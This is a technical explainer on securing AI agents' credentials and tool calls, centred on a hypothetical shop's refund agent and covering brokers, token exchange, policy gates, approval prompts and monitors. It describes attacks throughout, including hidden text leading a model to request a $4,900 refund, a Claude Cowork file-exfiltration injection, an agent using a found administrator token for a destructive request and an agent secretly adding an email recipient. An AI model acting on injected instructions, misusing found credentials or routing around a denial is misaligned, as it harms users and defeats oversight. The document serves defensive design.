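Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says tokens can be limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited further to a single environment. He concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Neither describes an ordinary token that could change domains but not delete data. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that environment might still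 have allowed the deletion. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested this way, so users can undo them.

Dhuri set up a similar situation in the laboratory, with repositories that contained an expired credential and a token with broad powers. In all five runs without a rules file, one of the three agents in this part of the study, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. With a one-page rules file in the repository, no found token reached the service, but in one of those runs the agent took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried to use it for a destructive request, which a gate blocked. Five runs are too few to tell whether the rules changed the agent's behaviour.

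### Misuse without a stolen credential

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after moving keys into a separate process. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, and the score for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12. The scores are judgements by the vendor's employees, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because moving a key does not change what the key permits or what an attacker's text can lead the model to request.

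Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. An attack got around this isolation with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the product has to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by also checking each request's credential and rejecting any that the product had not issued.

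The shop has the same weakness even if nobody sees its payment key. When hidden text leads the model to propose a refund of $4,900, the code behind `issue_refund` adds the real key and the provider pays, which makes the application a confused deputy. A key with fewer permissions would not solve this, because the shop needs a key that can issue refunds.

NVIDIA requires three conditions before an agent can act: the network allows the destination, the credential is valid and limited, and the agent has permission for that kind of action. The $4,900 refund could meet all three. NVIDIA also wants a person to review actions that change something, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. So if the shop pays many small refunds, code has to do most of the checking, by comparing the order, the amount and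 the card with the shop's records before each payment.

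## How a credential broker grants access for a single call

A credential broker is a service outside the model that stores credentials. For an approved call, it either attaches a stored credential to the request or issues a temporary one. The broker can be the function behind a tool, a network proxy, or a token service. These options differ in what the agent receives and how much a thief could do with it.

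### A server-side function with a stored token

The shop's simplest broker is the function behind `issue_refund`. After the gate allows a refund of $18.50, application code runs the function, which reads the payment key from a secret store, adds it to a request, sends the request to the provider and returns a short result. The function handles the key, the arguments and the provider's full reply, and the model gets only the tool's description and the short result.

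Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them* gives code for a similar arrangement with Google Calendar. The developer wraps the calendar tool in a few lines that name one permission, access to calendar events. At call time, Auth0's vault supplies the tool with a token for that permission alone. Handing over the user's full token would be easier, but an agent that only had to check a finance executive's meetings could also read all the executive's email and documents.

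Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a shared gateway that stores credentials for many tools. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, the developer registers each tool with exactly one way of logging in. For functions that run on AWS, this is a role with limited permissions. For many outside services, it is an API key or a set of OAuth credentials. (OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another service without sharing a password.)

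The key in this design is as powerful as before, so an attacker who breaks into the server can still do anything the key permits. Developers also have to write a function for every action. That is easy for an agent with three tools but harder for a coding agent, which writes its own commands and runs programs that read a key from an environment variable.

### A proxy that swaps a placeholder for the secret

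A network proxy lets such programs run unchanged. NVIDIA's *Providers* documents the one in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments:

1. The operator stores a key in OpenShell and attaches it to a sandbox when creating the sandbox.
2. At startup, the proxy puts a meaningless placeholder in the environment variable where the agent's code expects the key.
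3. The agent's code reads the variable and builds a web request with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy intercepts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the service.

The proxy can insert keys into headers, query parameters and URL paths, the last of which is where the messaging service Telegram expects them. It doesn't change request bodies or cookies, so a service that expects its key there needs another way to receive it.

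The proxy can replace a placeholder only if it can read the request. Web requests are normally encrypted all the way to the service, so the proxy has to end the agent's encrypted connection and open its own to the service. It therefore handles every such request in plain text, including any customer data. If the operator hasn't set this up for a destination, the request goes out with the placeholder still in it, and the service will presumably reject it. If the proxy finds a placeholder but has no matching key, it blocks the request and returns an error.

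A thief who copies the placeholder can't use it outside the sandbox, but inside the sandbox it works as well as the real key for any request the network rules allow.

The most serious mistake is to fill in secrets without checking the destination. Hidden text could lead the agent to send the payment placeholder to the attacker's server, and a proxy that skipped this check would replace it with the real key. The list of approved destinations that NVIDIA requires would stop that request, but a list may not be enough if it includes a service where anyone can open an account and inspect incoming requests. It is safer to tie each secret to its own host, so that the proxy fills in the payment key only in requests to the payment provider.

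NVIDIA's proxy doesn't alter replies, so a service that repeats a request's headers in an error message would send the real key into the sandbox. An agent whose credential lets it create keys could also request a new one, which would enter the sandbox without being replaced by a placeholder.

### A token service that issues a narrow token

The function and the proxy both depend on a stored key that usually permits far more than one call needs. A token service instead issues a new, short-lived credential for the call. The usual method is OAuth token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this as a request that trades one token for another.

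The shop's payment provider accepts only the secret key, so the shop can't get a narrower token from it. Instead, the shop can give the key to its own small refund service and have a token service issue tokens for that service. The shop also has to decide whose authority the refund uses. Customers can't issue refunds, so the authority has to come from someone who can, such as Dana, a hypothetical employee who runs the support queue.

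Once the gate has allowed the refund, application code sends the token service these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | The standard's identifier for token exchange | Marks the request as an exchange |
| `subject_token` | Dana's login token | Shows whose authority the call uses |
| `actor_token` | The agent's own token | Shows who will use the new token |
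| `resource` | `https://refunds.shop.example` | Names the service that will receive the new token |
| `scope` | `refund:order-1047` | Lists what the new token permits |

Two more fields give the types of the two input tokens. The standard requires only the grant type, the subject token and the subject token's type, so a company can follow it and still issue very broad tokens. Each service also defines its own scopes, so the shop's programmers have to program the refund service to interpret `refund:order-1047`.

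The token service checks both tokens and its own rules. Dana's login token can include a `may_act` field that names the agent as a permitted stand-in. The application code should also have to prove its own identity, because otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. If everything is in order, the token service returns a new token with these contents:

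```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "refund:order-1047",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796428860
}
```

The fields give the issuer (`iss`), the intended recipient or audience (`aud`), the person whose authority the call uses (`sub`), the agent acting for that person (`act`), the permission, and the times of issue and expiry in seconds. This token lasts 60 seconds, like one of the examples in the standard. The token service signs the contents, so nobody can change the order number without invalidating the signature. The refund service checks the signature, recipient, expiry and permission before it uses the provider's key.

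The application code and the token service handle all three tokens, so the model doesn't need to see any of them. Anyone who copies the new token during its 60-second lifetime can use it for order 1047. The application code should also fill in the scope from the approved call, so that hidden text can't change which order the token covers.

A token service can also wait for a person's approval. In Auth0's example of an online purchase, the user's phone displays a question such as "Do you want to buy 3 headphones", and Auth0 issues the token only after the user agrees.

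AWS made token exchange generally available in its identity service for agents on April 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* follows an employee's question about sales through to Salesforce, a customer database:

1. The employee logs in, and AWS's platform checks the login token before any of the agent's code runs.
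2. The platform gives the agent's code an internal token tied to both the employee and the agent. This token works only with AWS's own agent services.
3. The agent's code presents the internal token to the identity service and asks for access to Salesforce.
4. The identity service fetches the company's Salesforce client secret from storage and makes the exchange.
5. Salesforce returns a token with the employee's permissions, which the identity service passes to the agent's code.

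Salesforce then returns only the records that this employee may see, whatever query the agent writes. The agent's code receives the employee's Salesforce token but never the client secret, so a compromised agent could do anything the token permits until it expires. JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* describes a variant in which AWS's gateway makes the exchange, which can keep the new token out of the agent's code as well.

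### What a thief gains from a key or a token

Suppose the shop takes 100 orders a day at an average of $64. A thief copies the provider's key on the day it is created, the key lasts a year, and nobody notices. Even if the provider caps each refund at the order's price, the thief could refund 100 × 365 × $64 = $2,336,000.

A thief who copies the token for order 1047 has at most 60 seconds to use it and can refund at most $64, provided the refund service counts earlier refunds on the order. That compares with a year and about $2.3 million.

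This comparison understates the risk from tokens, because the shop keeps issuing new ones. It issues 3,650 a year, so a thief who could keep reading them for a year could refund up to 3,650 × $64 = $233,600, a tenth of the figure for the key. But the thief would have to use each token within a minute and would lose access once someone closed the leak. Short lifetimes help most with one-off leaks, such as a saved conversation that someone reads a week later.

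### Tokens bound to one recipient or one key

The `aud` field binds a token to one recipient. The shop's order database would have to reject the refund token, because that token is meant for a different service.

Uber applies this rule to every step between its agents. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an example in which an engineer asks one agent about an alert, that agent calls a second, and the second calls a tool. Each step requires a new token that names a single recipient and lasts minutes. Before issuing a token, Uber's token service checks a register to confirm that the agent is allowed to run in the program making the request, which prevents a program from posing as another program's agent.

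Thousands of Uber's internal agents use the system. Uber found that 99% of exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds, so 50 in a row would normally add less than two seconds to a task. The shop makes only one exchange per refund, so the delay would hardly matter there.

A token with a named recipient is usually still a bearer token, so the recipient accepts it from anyone who has it. Binding the token to a cryptographic key removes this weakness. The token service writes a fingerprint of the caller's public key into the token, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key each time it uses the token, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it.

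This helps less if the private key is stored in a file that the agent can read, because an attacker can then take both. If the broker holds the key, the attacker would have to break into the broker.

### Transaction tokens

A refund may pass through several of the shop's services, such as a fraud check and an accounting system, before it reaches the provider. The token for order 1047 doesn't include the amount, so a compromised service could change the refund from $18.50 to $64.00.

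*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that also contains the details of the call. In its example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and the `tctx` field records the action, the stock and the quantity. For the shop, the field would record a refund of $18.50 on order 1047 to the customer's original card. Each service passes the token on unchanged and can compare it with the request it receives. Someone who stole the token could then only repeat the approved refund to the same card.

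A token can still be used more than once. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not resistant to replay attacks". They want it to last minutes or less, and the one in their example lasts six minutes. Each token also has a unique transaction number. A service can store these numbers and refuse repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of the service run without shared memory.

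A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls. The shop's services could use it among themselves, but the payment provider would still require the secret key. The proposal also lets each service decide how to use the token's contents, so a refund service that never compares the amounts gains little from them.

The proposal is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The OAuth working group had reached consensus on it by August 2026 and was waiting for the accompanying write-up. The group aimed to submit the draft to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, in December 2026.

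### Acting as the user or as the agent

An agent can log in to a service as itself, as the user, or as itself on the user's behalf. The choice affects what the agent can access and what the records show.

An agent that runs under its own identity needs enough access to serve everyone who uses it, and its code has to filter the results for each person. If a bug or an attacker's text makes the filter fail, someone in sales could read the finance department's invoices. This is the confused deputy problem again, and AWS lists running every call with the agent's permissions as a common mistake. It also makes actions harder to trace to a person. At Uber, a proposed code change could appear under a monitoring agent's name, with no record of the engineer whose request led to it.

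If the agent acts as the user, the service applies the user's permissions. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the service can't tell the agent from the user. Someone in sales can no longer use the agent to read the invoices, but the agent may be able to do everything that person can, unless its token grants fewer permissions. Impersonation also makes the records misleading. If the shop's agent impersonated Dana, her name would be on refunds she had never seen.

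Delegation keeps both identities in the token, as in the refund example. The refund service can check that Dana may issue refunds and that this agent may do so for her, and it can record both names. NVIDIA similarly recommends limiting an agent's permissions to a subset of its user's.

When several agents are involved, the `act` field can contain the whole chain. Under the standard, services base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. Uber uses a customised version that lets its tool gateway take the full chain into account.

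Products don't always make the difference between delegation and impersonation clear. According to AWS's announcement, the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent. But AWS's Salesforce example sets the actor token to "None", and the standard requires an actor token for delegation. By that definition, the agent impersonates the employee. A company that wants both identities in Salesforce's records would have to check what its own configuration produces.

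An agent that works without a user, such as one that checks stock every night, has to act under its own identity, and the best protection is to give it few permissions. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes rules for tasks started by a person and tasks started by an agent. When a person starts the task, the token can identify the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. When the agent starts it alone, the agent is normally the subject and the token has no actor. The draft is an individual proposal without a working group's backing, and the May 2026 version had an expiry date of November 23.

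McGuinness (2026) points out in another individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't define a consistent way to describe the actor across token types. Until they do, two services may record the same agent differently, which makes it harder to trace a call from one to the other.

Work on how agents prove their identity has more support. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. An IETF working group on the identity of running software adopted the draft. By September 2026 a working group version had replaced it, though this work is at an earlier stage than transaction tokens.

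### Remaining weaknesses

A broker collects secrets in one place. In NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product for running agents, the OpenShell gateway is the "only system of record for stored credentials", according to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*. This keeps keys off the disk of the machine that hosts the agents, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway could get all of them. A token service's signing key is a similar weak point, since a thief could use it to write valid tokens for any order.

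AWS's vault releases a stored credential only to the agent and user that originally obtained it together, which limits what a single compromised agent can take. This rule doesn't help if the attacker controls the vault itself. Even so, one well-guarded store is probably easier to protect than keys scattered through configuration files, and its logs record who used which credential.

Many services offer only coarse permissions, and a broker can't obtain a narrower token than the service can issue. In an Auth0 example, an agent that handles software incidents uses engineers' GitHub tokens with the `repo` permission, which covers far more than merging one change. The agent has to wait for an engineer's approval before it merges anything, which limits what it does but doesn't narrow the token. The merge then goes through under that engineer's name.

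AWS's own services differ in the same way. In its guide, the agent exchanges the employee's login token for database credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to records from that employee's department. AWS's document search has no equivalent control, so the agent's code has to add the department filter. Where stricter isolation is necessary, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department. The shop's refund service similarly makes up for a broad key by adding a limit that the payment provider doesn't offer.

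Revocation can also lag. NVIDIA says a changed key reaches all running sandboxes within about five seconds. With token exchange, the delay depends on the new token's lifetime, because the standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the shop cancels Dana's login ten seconds after the agent gets its refund token, the token can still work for another 50 seconds. A token in another of the standard's examples lasts an hour, which would give a thief much more time to use it.

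The security company Keycard avoids part of this delay for remote tools. Its *Platform-Managed Policy* describes remote tools that have no standing credentials and request access for every call, so Keycard can refuse the next call. For commands on an engineer's own machine, however, Keycard fixes the version of the rules when a session starts, so a session that began before a change continues under the old rules until it ends.

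## The path of a tool call through the policy engine

A broker should release a credential only for a call that the gate has allowed. Suppose the shop has four rules for `issue_refund`:

- The order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.
- The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
- The refund and all earlier refunds on the order add up to no more than the customer paid.
- A person approves any refund above $50.

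The agent proposes two refunds on order 1047, for which the customer paid $64.00. One is the $18.50 the customer requested, to the card used for the order. The other is the $4,900 specified in the hidden text, to a new card.

### Enforcement point, policy engine and sources of facts

The enforcement point is the code that holds a call, then runs or refuses it. The policy engine, which security engineers also call the decision point, only returns a verdict. Other systems, such as the order database and the login session, supply the facts that the rules refer to.

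The *Agent Control Specification*, the policy layer of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, strictly separates these roles. The application code collects the relevant facts and sends them with each call, and the engine stores nothing between calls. The shop can therefore test a new rule on last month's refunds before relying on it. But the engine can use only the facts it receives, so if the shop's code leaves out earlier refunds, a carelessly written rule may treat them as zero.

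### Two refunds and nine stages

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | The model's tool call | The same call, held back from the tool | The tool runs before any check |
| Parsing | The held call | The tool's name and arguments in one standard form | The check and the tool can read the same text differently |
| Schema check | The standard form | A well-formed call or a refusal | Unexpected arguments slip past rules that don't mention them |
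| Fact gathering | The order number and the session | Who is asking, who owns the order, what they paid, earlier refunds | The rules have only the model's word |
| Evaluation | The call, the facts and the rules | A result for each rule | Any well-formed call can run |
| Verdict | The results | Allow, deny or ask a person, with a reason | A failed rule has no consequence |
| Credential issue | An allowed call | A credential for that call | The agent needs a standing credential, which also works for calls the gate refused |
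| Execution | The checked arguments and the credential | A receipt or an error | The customer gets no money |
| Logging | The call, the verdict and the outcome | A lasting record | Nobody can later show why a payment went out |

Both refunds reach the enforcement point as text, which the gate parses once. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program for running agents that turns each call into an identifier, a tool name, the arguments, the registered tool that the name refers to, and notes for the permission check. A shorter version for the shop's $18.50 refund could look like this:

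```json
{
  "id": "call-7",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "args": { "order": 1047, "cents": 1850, "card": "card-31" }
}
```

Using whole cents prevents the checker and the payment function from reading the same amount differently. If the model writes "4,900", a checker that treats the comma as a decimal point parses it as $4.90, which is under the cap, while the payment function may parse it as $4,900. The function should therefore receive the parsed value, not the model's original text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way and forwards only the arguments it has checked.

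Both refunds pass the schema check, because each has one order, one amount and one card. The check is meant to catch more unusual calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an attack that sends two amounts, 10,000 and −10,000, so that a rule that adds them up gets zero. A schema that accepts only one amount and rejects unknown arguments stops this attack.

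Next, the enforcement point looks up the session and the order. The customer who opened the ticket owns order 1047, paid 6,400 cents with card-31 and has had no refunds. The engine can then evaluate the rules. Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function, which in plain words is:

```
D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask a person, or deny
```

For the shop, the state is the facts in its records and the policy is the four rules. The $18.50 refund is allowed because it goes to the right customer and the right card, brings total refunds to 1,850 cents, within the 6,400-cent limit, and is below $50. The $4,900 refund is denied because 490,000 cents is over the limit and the new card did not pay for the order. It is also above $50, which would normally require approval, but a denial should take priority so that nobody has to review a refund the shop would never permit.

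The broker then issues its short-lived token for order 1047, the refund service pays $18.50, and the provider returns a receipt. The $4,900 refund gets no token and never runs. The model receives a denial, and the log records the attempt.

Jin and colleagues require a log to show a decision before each tool starts and an outcome after it. If a refund in the shop's log has a start but no decision, it bypassed the gate. aioc's *RFC-0002* (2026), a design document for another agent program, also calls for the log to include the reason and, where available, the version of the rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry so that later tampering can be detected. The Agent Governance Toolkit leaves arguments and secrets out of its logs by default. That protects customers' data, but the shop would need to keep amounts and card references in a protected record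 to reconstruct a disputed refund.

### Facts from records instead of the model

If `issue_refund` had an argument for the amount the customer paid, hidden text could lead the model to write 4,900 there, and the cap check would pass. *The Claws in Plain Sight* therefore doesn't count the model's prose, retrieved documents or any claim of authority inside the arguments as evidence for a decision. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, updates its facts only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages. A customer's message can show that they agreed to a refund, but the shop would still look up the amount paid in its database, because the customer may be the attacker.

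A policy can easily end up relying on a model's claim by accident. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the policy lets a support agent send a reply without review if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model writes that argument, so text that gets it to send a harmful reply can probably also get it to write 0.95.

Anthropic takes similar care with auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews the agent's actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". The reviewer also doesn't receive tool results, where injected text usually arrives. These omissions make the reviewer harder to mislead, but its verdicts are still a model's judgements and not deterministic.

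The gate also has to check the call against the right record. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The card is a valid payment method in the customer's profile, so the call passes a general card check. The refund rule uses the order's payment history instead, which shows that the order was paid for with a gift card, so the gate returns the call for correction.

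### Default deny and failing closed

Under default deny, the gate blocks every call that no rule explicitly permits. If a developer gives the agent a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool, so the mistake leads to a complaint rather than a financial loss.

Agentao's published procedure, by contrast, first applies fixed safety checks and several sets of rules, then runs any call that matches none of them unless someone has marked the tool as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, and it refuses unknown tools, but the new store-credit tool would be a known tool without a rule, so that refusal would not cover it. RFC-0002 is stricter and refuses a call when nobody has configured a policy, when the policy returns a result without a reason, and when the policy code crashes.

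A policy engine fails closed if it refuses a call when the check itself breaks or times out. This is harder to do when a rule contains the word "not". Suppose the shop allows refunds only to cards that are not on a list of stolen cards. If the lookup fails and returns nothing, "not on the list" can appear to be true, and the refund goes through. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating an error differently from a false answer. Its gate allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all relevant checks finish without an error.

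Failing closed means an outage of the order database stops every refund. The shop can accept that, because a refund can wait an hour. If an agent has urgent work during an outage, its operator needs a fallback that a person controls.

### The gap between check and use

An agent revises its plan as results come in, so a call that runs may not have been in the original plan. For this reason, a demonstration published by HackerNoon sends every call by an agent called OpenClaw to Cedar, a policy engine, immediately before execution. This takes more work than checking the plan once.

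The facts can also change after a program checks them, so the program acts on an old answer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if what it read could not have changed.

A check just before execution makes the gap much shorter but doesn't close it:

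1. The gate reads that order 1047 has had no refunds and allows the agent's $18.50.
2. Dana, who runs the support queue, is on the phone with the same customer and refunds $50.00 from her own screen.
3. The refund service pays the agent's $18.50.

The customer has now received $68.50 for a $64.00 order, although the gate's decision was correct for the record it read. Overpayment can also happen within a single model response. Agentao checks all the calls in a response before it runs any of them, so two $40 refunds could each be within the cap but together exceed it.

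Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization and triggered it by having 256 operations compete for a budget with room for only 50. In one setup, the program read the spending total, passed it to Cedar with the request, and then carried out the operation. About 81 operations went through on average. Cedar applied the rule correctly each time, but the total it received was sometimes out of date. With methods that protected the total until the operation finished, exactly 50 went through. Peng and Wu designed the test to cause as many collisions as possible, so a small shop would see far fewer.

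Speed alone doesn't solve the problem. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools so that the second action followed the first without waiting for the model. This cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, but Dana's refund could still arrive in that time.

#### Atomic checks

An atomic operation happens completely or not at all, and nothing else can come between its parts. The shop can make the database check the cap and record the refund in one such operation:

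```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 1850
WHERE id = 1047 AND refunded + 1850 <= paid;
```

If Dana's $50.00 is already in the record, the condition fails, because 5,000 + 1,850 cents is more than 6,400. The database changes nothing, and the refund service stops. This works only if Dana's screen uses the same kind of statement, because the condition counts only refunds that are in the record.

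The drawback is that part of the policy is now in the payment code. Peng and Wu object that anyone who changes a rule must also change code that handles money. Their system, MasuGate, keeps the rules separate and has each tool declare which shared records it reads and changes, so that MasuGate can protect those records from the time of the check until the operation finishes. The database statement may be easier for a shop with one cap, but a company with dozens of changing rules has more reason to keep them out of the payment code.

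The payment provider is outside the shop's database. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) notes that a record of permissions and an external tool generally can't share one atomic operation. The shop should therefore reserve the $18.50 in its own records, contact the provider, and then mark the refund as complete. If the provider doesn't answer, the shop can't tell whether the money went out. Sankar and colleagues then keep the reservation and don't retry automatically. A retry is safe if it carries the same identifier as the original request and the receiving system recognises it. The scheme in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) returns the earlier receipt for an exact repeat and denies a different request with the same identifier.

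#### Hashes and single-use approvals

The arguments, like the facts, can change after the check. To detect changed arguments, the gate can compute a hash of the call in its standard form. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the input changes. Just before execution, the gate computes the hash again and refuses the call if the two hashes differ.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that also stores the approved call and executes only the stored copy. If the agent sends different arguments with an old approval, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. They also found that, for three of five sample decimal numbers, Microsoft's toolkit would produce a different hash from a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch leads to a refusal, which is safe but inconvenient. Expressing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

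An approval should also work only once, or the agent could use approval for one $18.50 refund to make three. *Agenra* (2026) uses up the approval even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new one.

### Asking a person

If hidden text leads the model to propose refunding the full $64.00 to the original card, the refund passes the first three rules. But because it is above $50, the gate holds it for Dana's approval.

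Dana's decision depends on whether the agent or trusted code writes the prompt she reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested this on language models acting as approvers, not on people. In one test with 15 models, a user asked an agent to email a report to a boss, and the agent secretly added an outsider as a blind-copy recipient. All 15 models approved the request when the prompt contained the agent's own description, which left out the outsider, and all 15 refused when trusted code wrote the prompt from the actual call. Across all the attacks tried on these models, the trusted prompt raised the share caught from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

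In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each person six harmless and six harmful requests. Some of the harmful requests looked innocent in isolation, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had earlier filled with forbidden data.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
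|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The final improvement could be due to chance, because the estimated range for the difference includes zero. The overall trend is more convincing, but even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

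Dana's prompt should therefore state that the agent has requested a refund of $64.00 to the original card, that the customer paid $64.00 for order 1047 and that the shop has refunded nothing so far. It should take these values from the call and the database. It should show the customer's message below them, with hidden characters made visible, because the message shows that the customer asked for only $18.50. The prompt should label any explanation from the agent as unverified.

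#### Tying the answer to the call

Dana's approval has to apply to the exact refund she saw. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs for running agents and could test this in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, the call could change after a person approved it. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when the task resumes, so anyone who can change that state can change the refund. These are the default behaviors, and a careful developer can prevent such changes by storing the approved call or a hash of it.

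Approval also takes time, and a colleague may refund the order before Dana answers. The gate therefore has to check the cap again before paying, or reserve the $64.00 while it waits. Checking again is simpler, but the gate may then refuse a refund that Dana has just approved.

#### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command per session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was arguing for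 its reviewer, and people may do better at work than testers who had no project of their own to lose. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to be cautious about relying on frequent prompts.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more approval of unwanted actions among people outside the software industry. In a simulated day with an assistant, 34 participants had to approve or deny each of its 18 actions. They approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests that reached them. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.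 But choosing "ask me" postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request, which is when people were least strict.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had avoided prompts by switching on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` can run anything the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. The shop should therefore not turn Dana's habit of clicking "approve" into a permanent rule.

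An attacker can deliberately cause approval fatigue by making the agent send request after request. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven programs, and none limited the number of waiting approvals. Their own gateway does, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. The best protection is to ask for approval rarely. The shop's code can approve ordinary refunds and reject impossible ones, so Dana reviews only the few that need judgement.

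### What a denial tells the model

The gate can return a denial with or without a reason. Sankar and colleagues compared the two using five of Alibaba's Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. When the agents learned only that a call had not run, they often tried it again. When the denial also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

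An attacker can also learn about the rules from the reasons the engine returns. If the model learns that refunds above $50 need approval, it may repeat this to the customer, who can then ask for $49.99 or for two refunds of $32. The cap is less sensitive, because knowing it doesn't help anyone exceed it, but a model under an attacker's influence can still replace its $4,900 request with one for $64.00 once a message includes the cap. The shop can reduce the damage by applying the $50 threshold to the total refunded on an order, so that splitting a refund doesn't avoid review.

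RFC-0002 keeps an internal reason in the log and gives the model a separate public reason. It also returns the internal reason as a code, so the code must be safe to reveal too. For the $4,900 refund, the shop's log can record both failed rules with their values, while the public reason is only that refunds must go to the original card and can't exceed the amount paid. The public reason should also leave out facts about other people. For example, "order not available" reveals less than "Order 1052 belongs to another customer", which confirms that the order exists.

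*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way after a denial. This is useful when the new route is harmless, but an agent whose refund call is denied could also go looking for a stray payment key. Agentao tells the model not to attempt the denied action by other means, and Anthropic gives Claude Code a similar instruction. Because the model may not follow an instruction, Anthropic also stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and turns to the user. If no user is available, the program ends.

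## Where the check is placed

The shop can run the check in the agent's own program, on the path between the agent and its tools, or in the service that pays the refund. The check has the same stages in each place, but the facts available to it and the ways to bypass it differ.

| | Hook in the agent's program | Gateway | Downstream service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Every tool call the program makes, including shell commands and file edits | Calls to tools behind the gateway, with the arguments and the caller's identity | Requests to that service, compared with its current records |
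| What can avoid it | A script that does more than its command shows; an agent started without the hook | Shell commands and direct connections to a tool | Requests to any other service |
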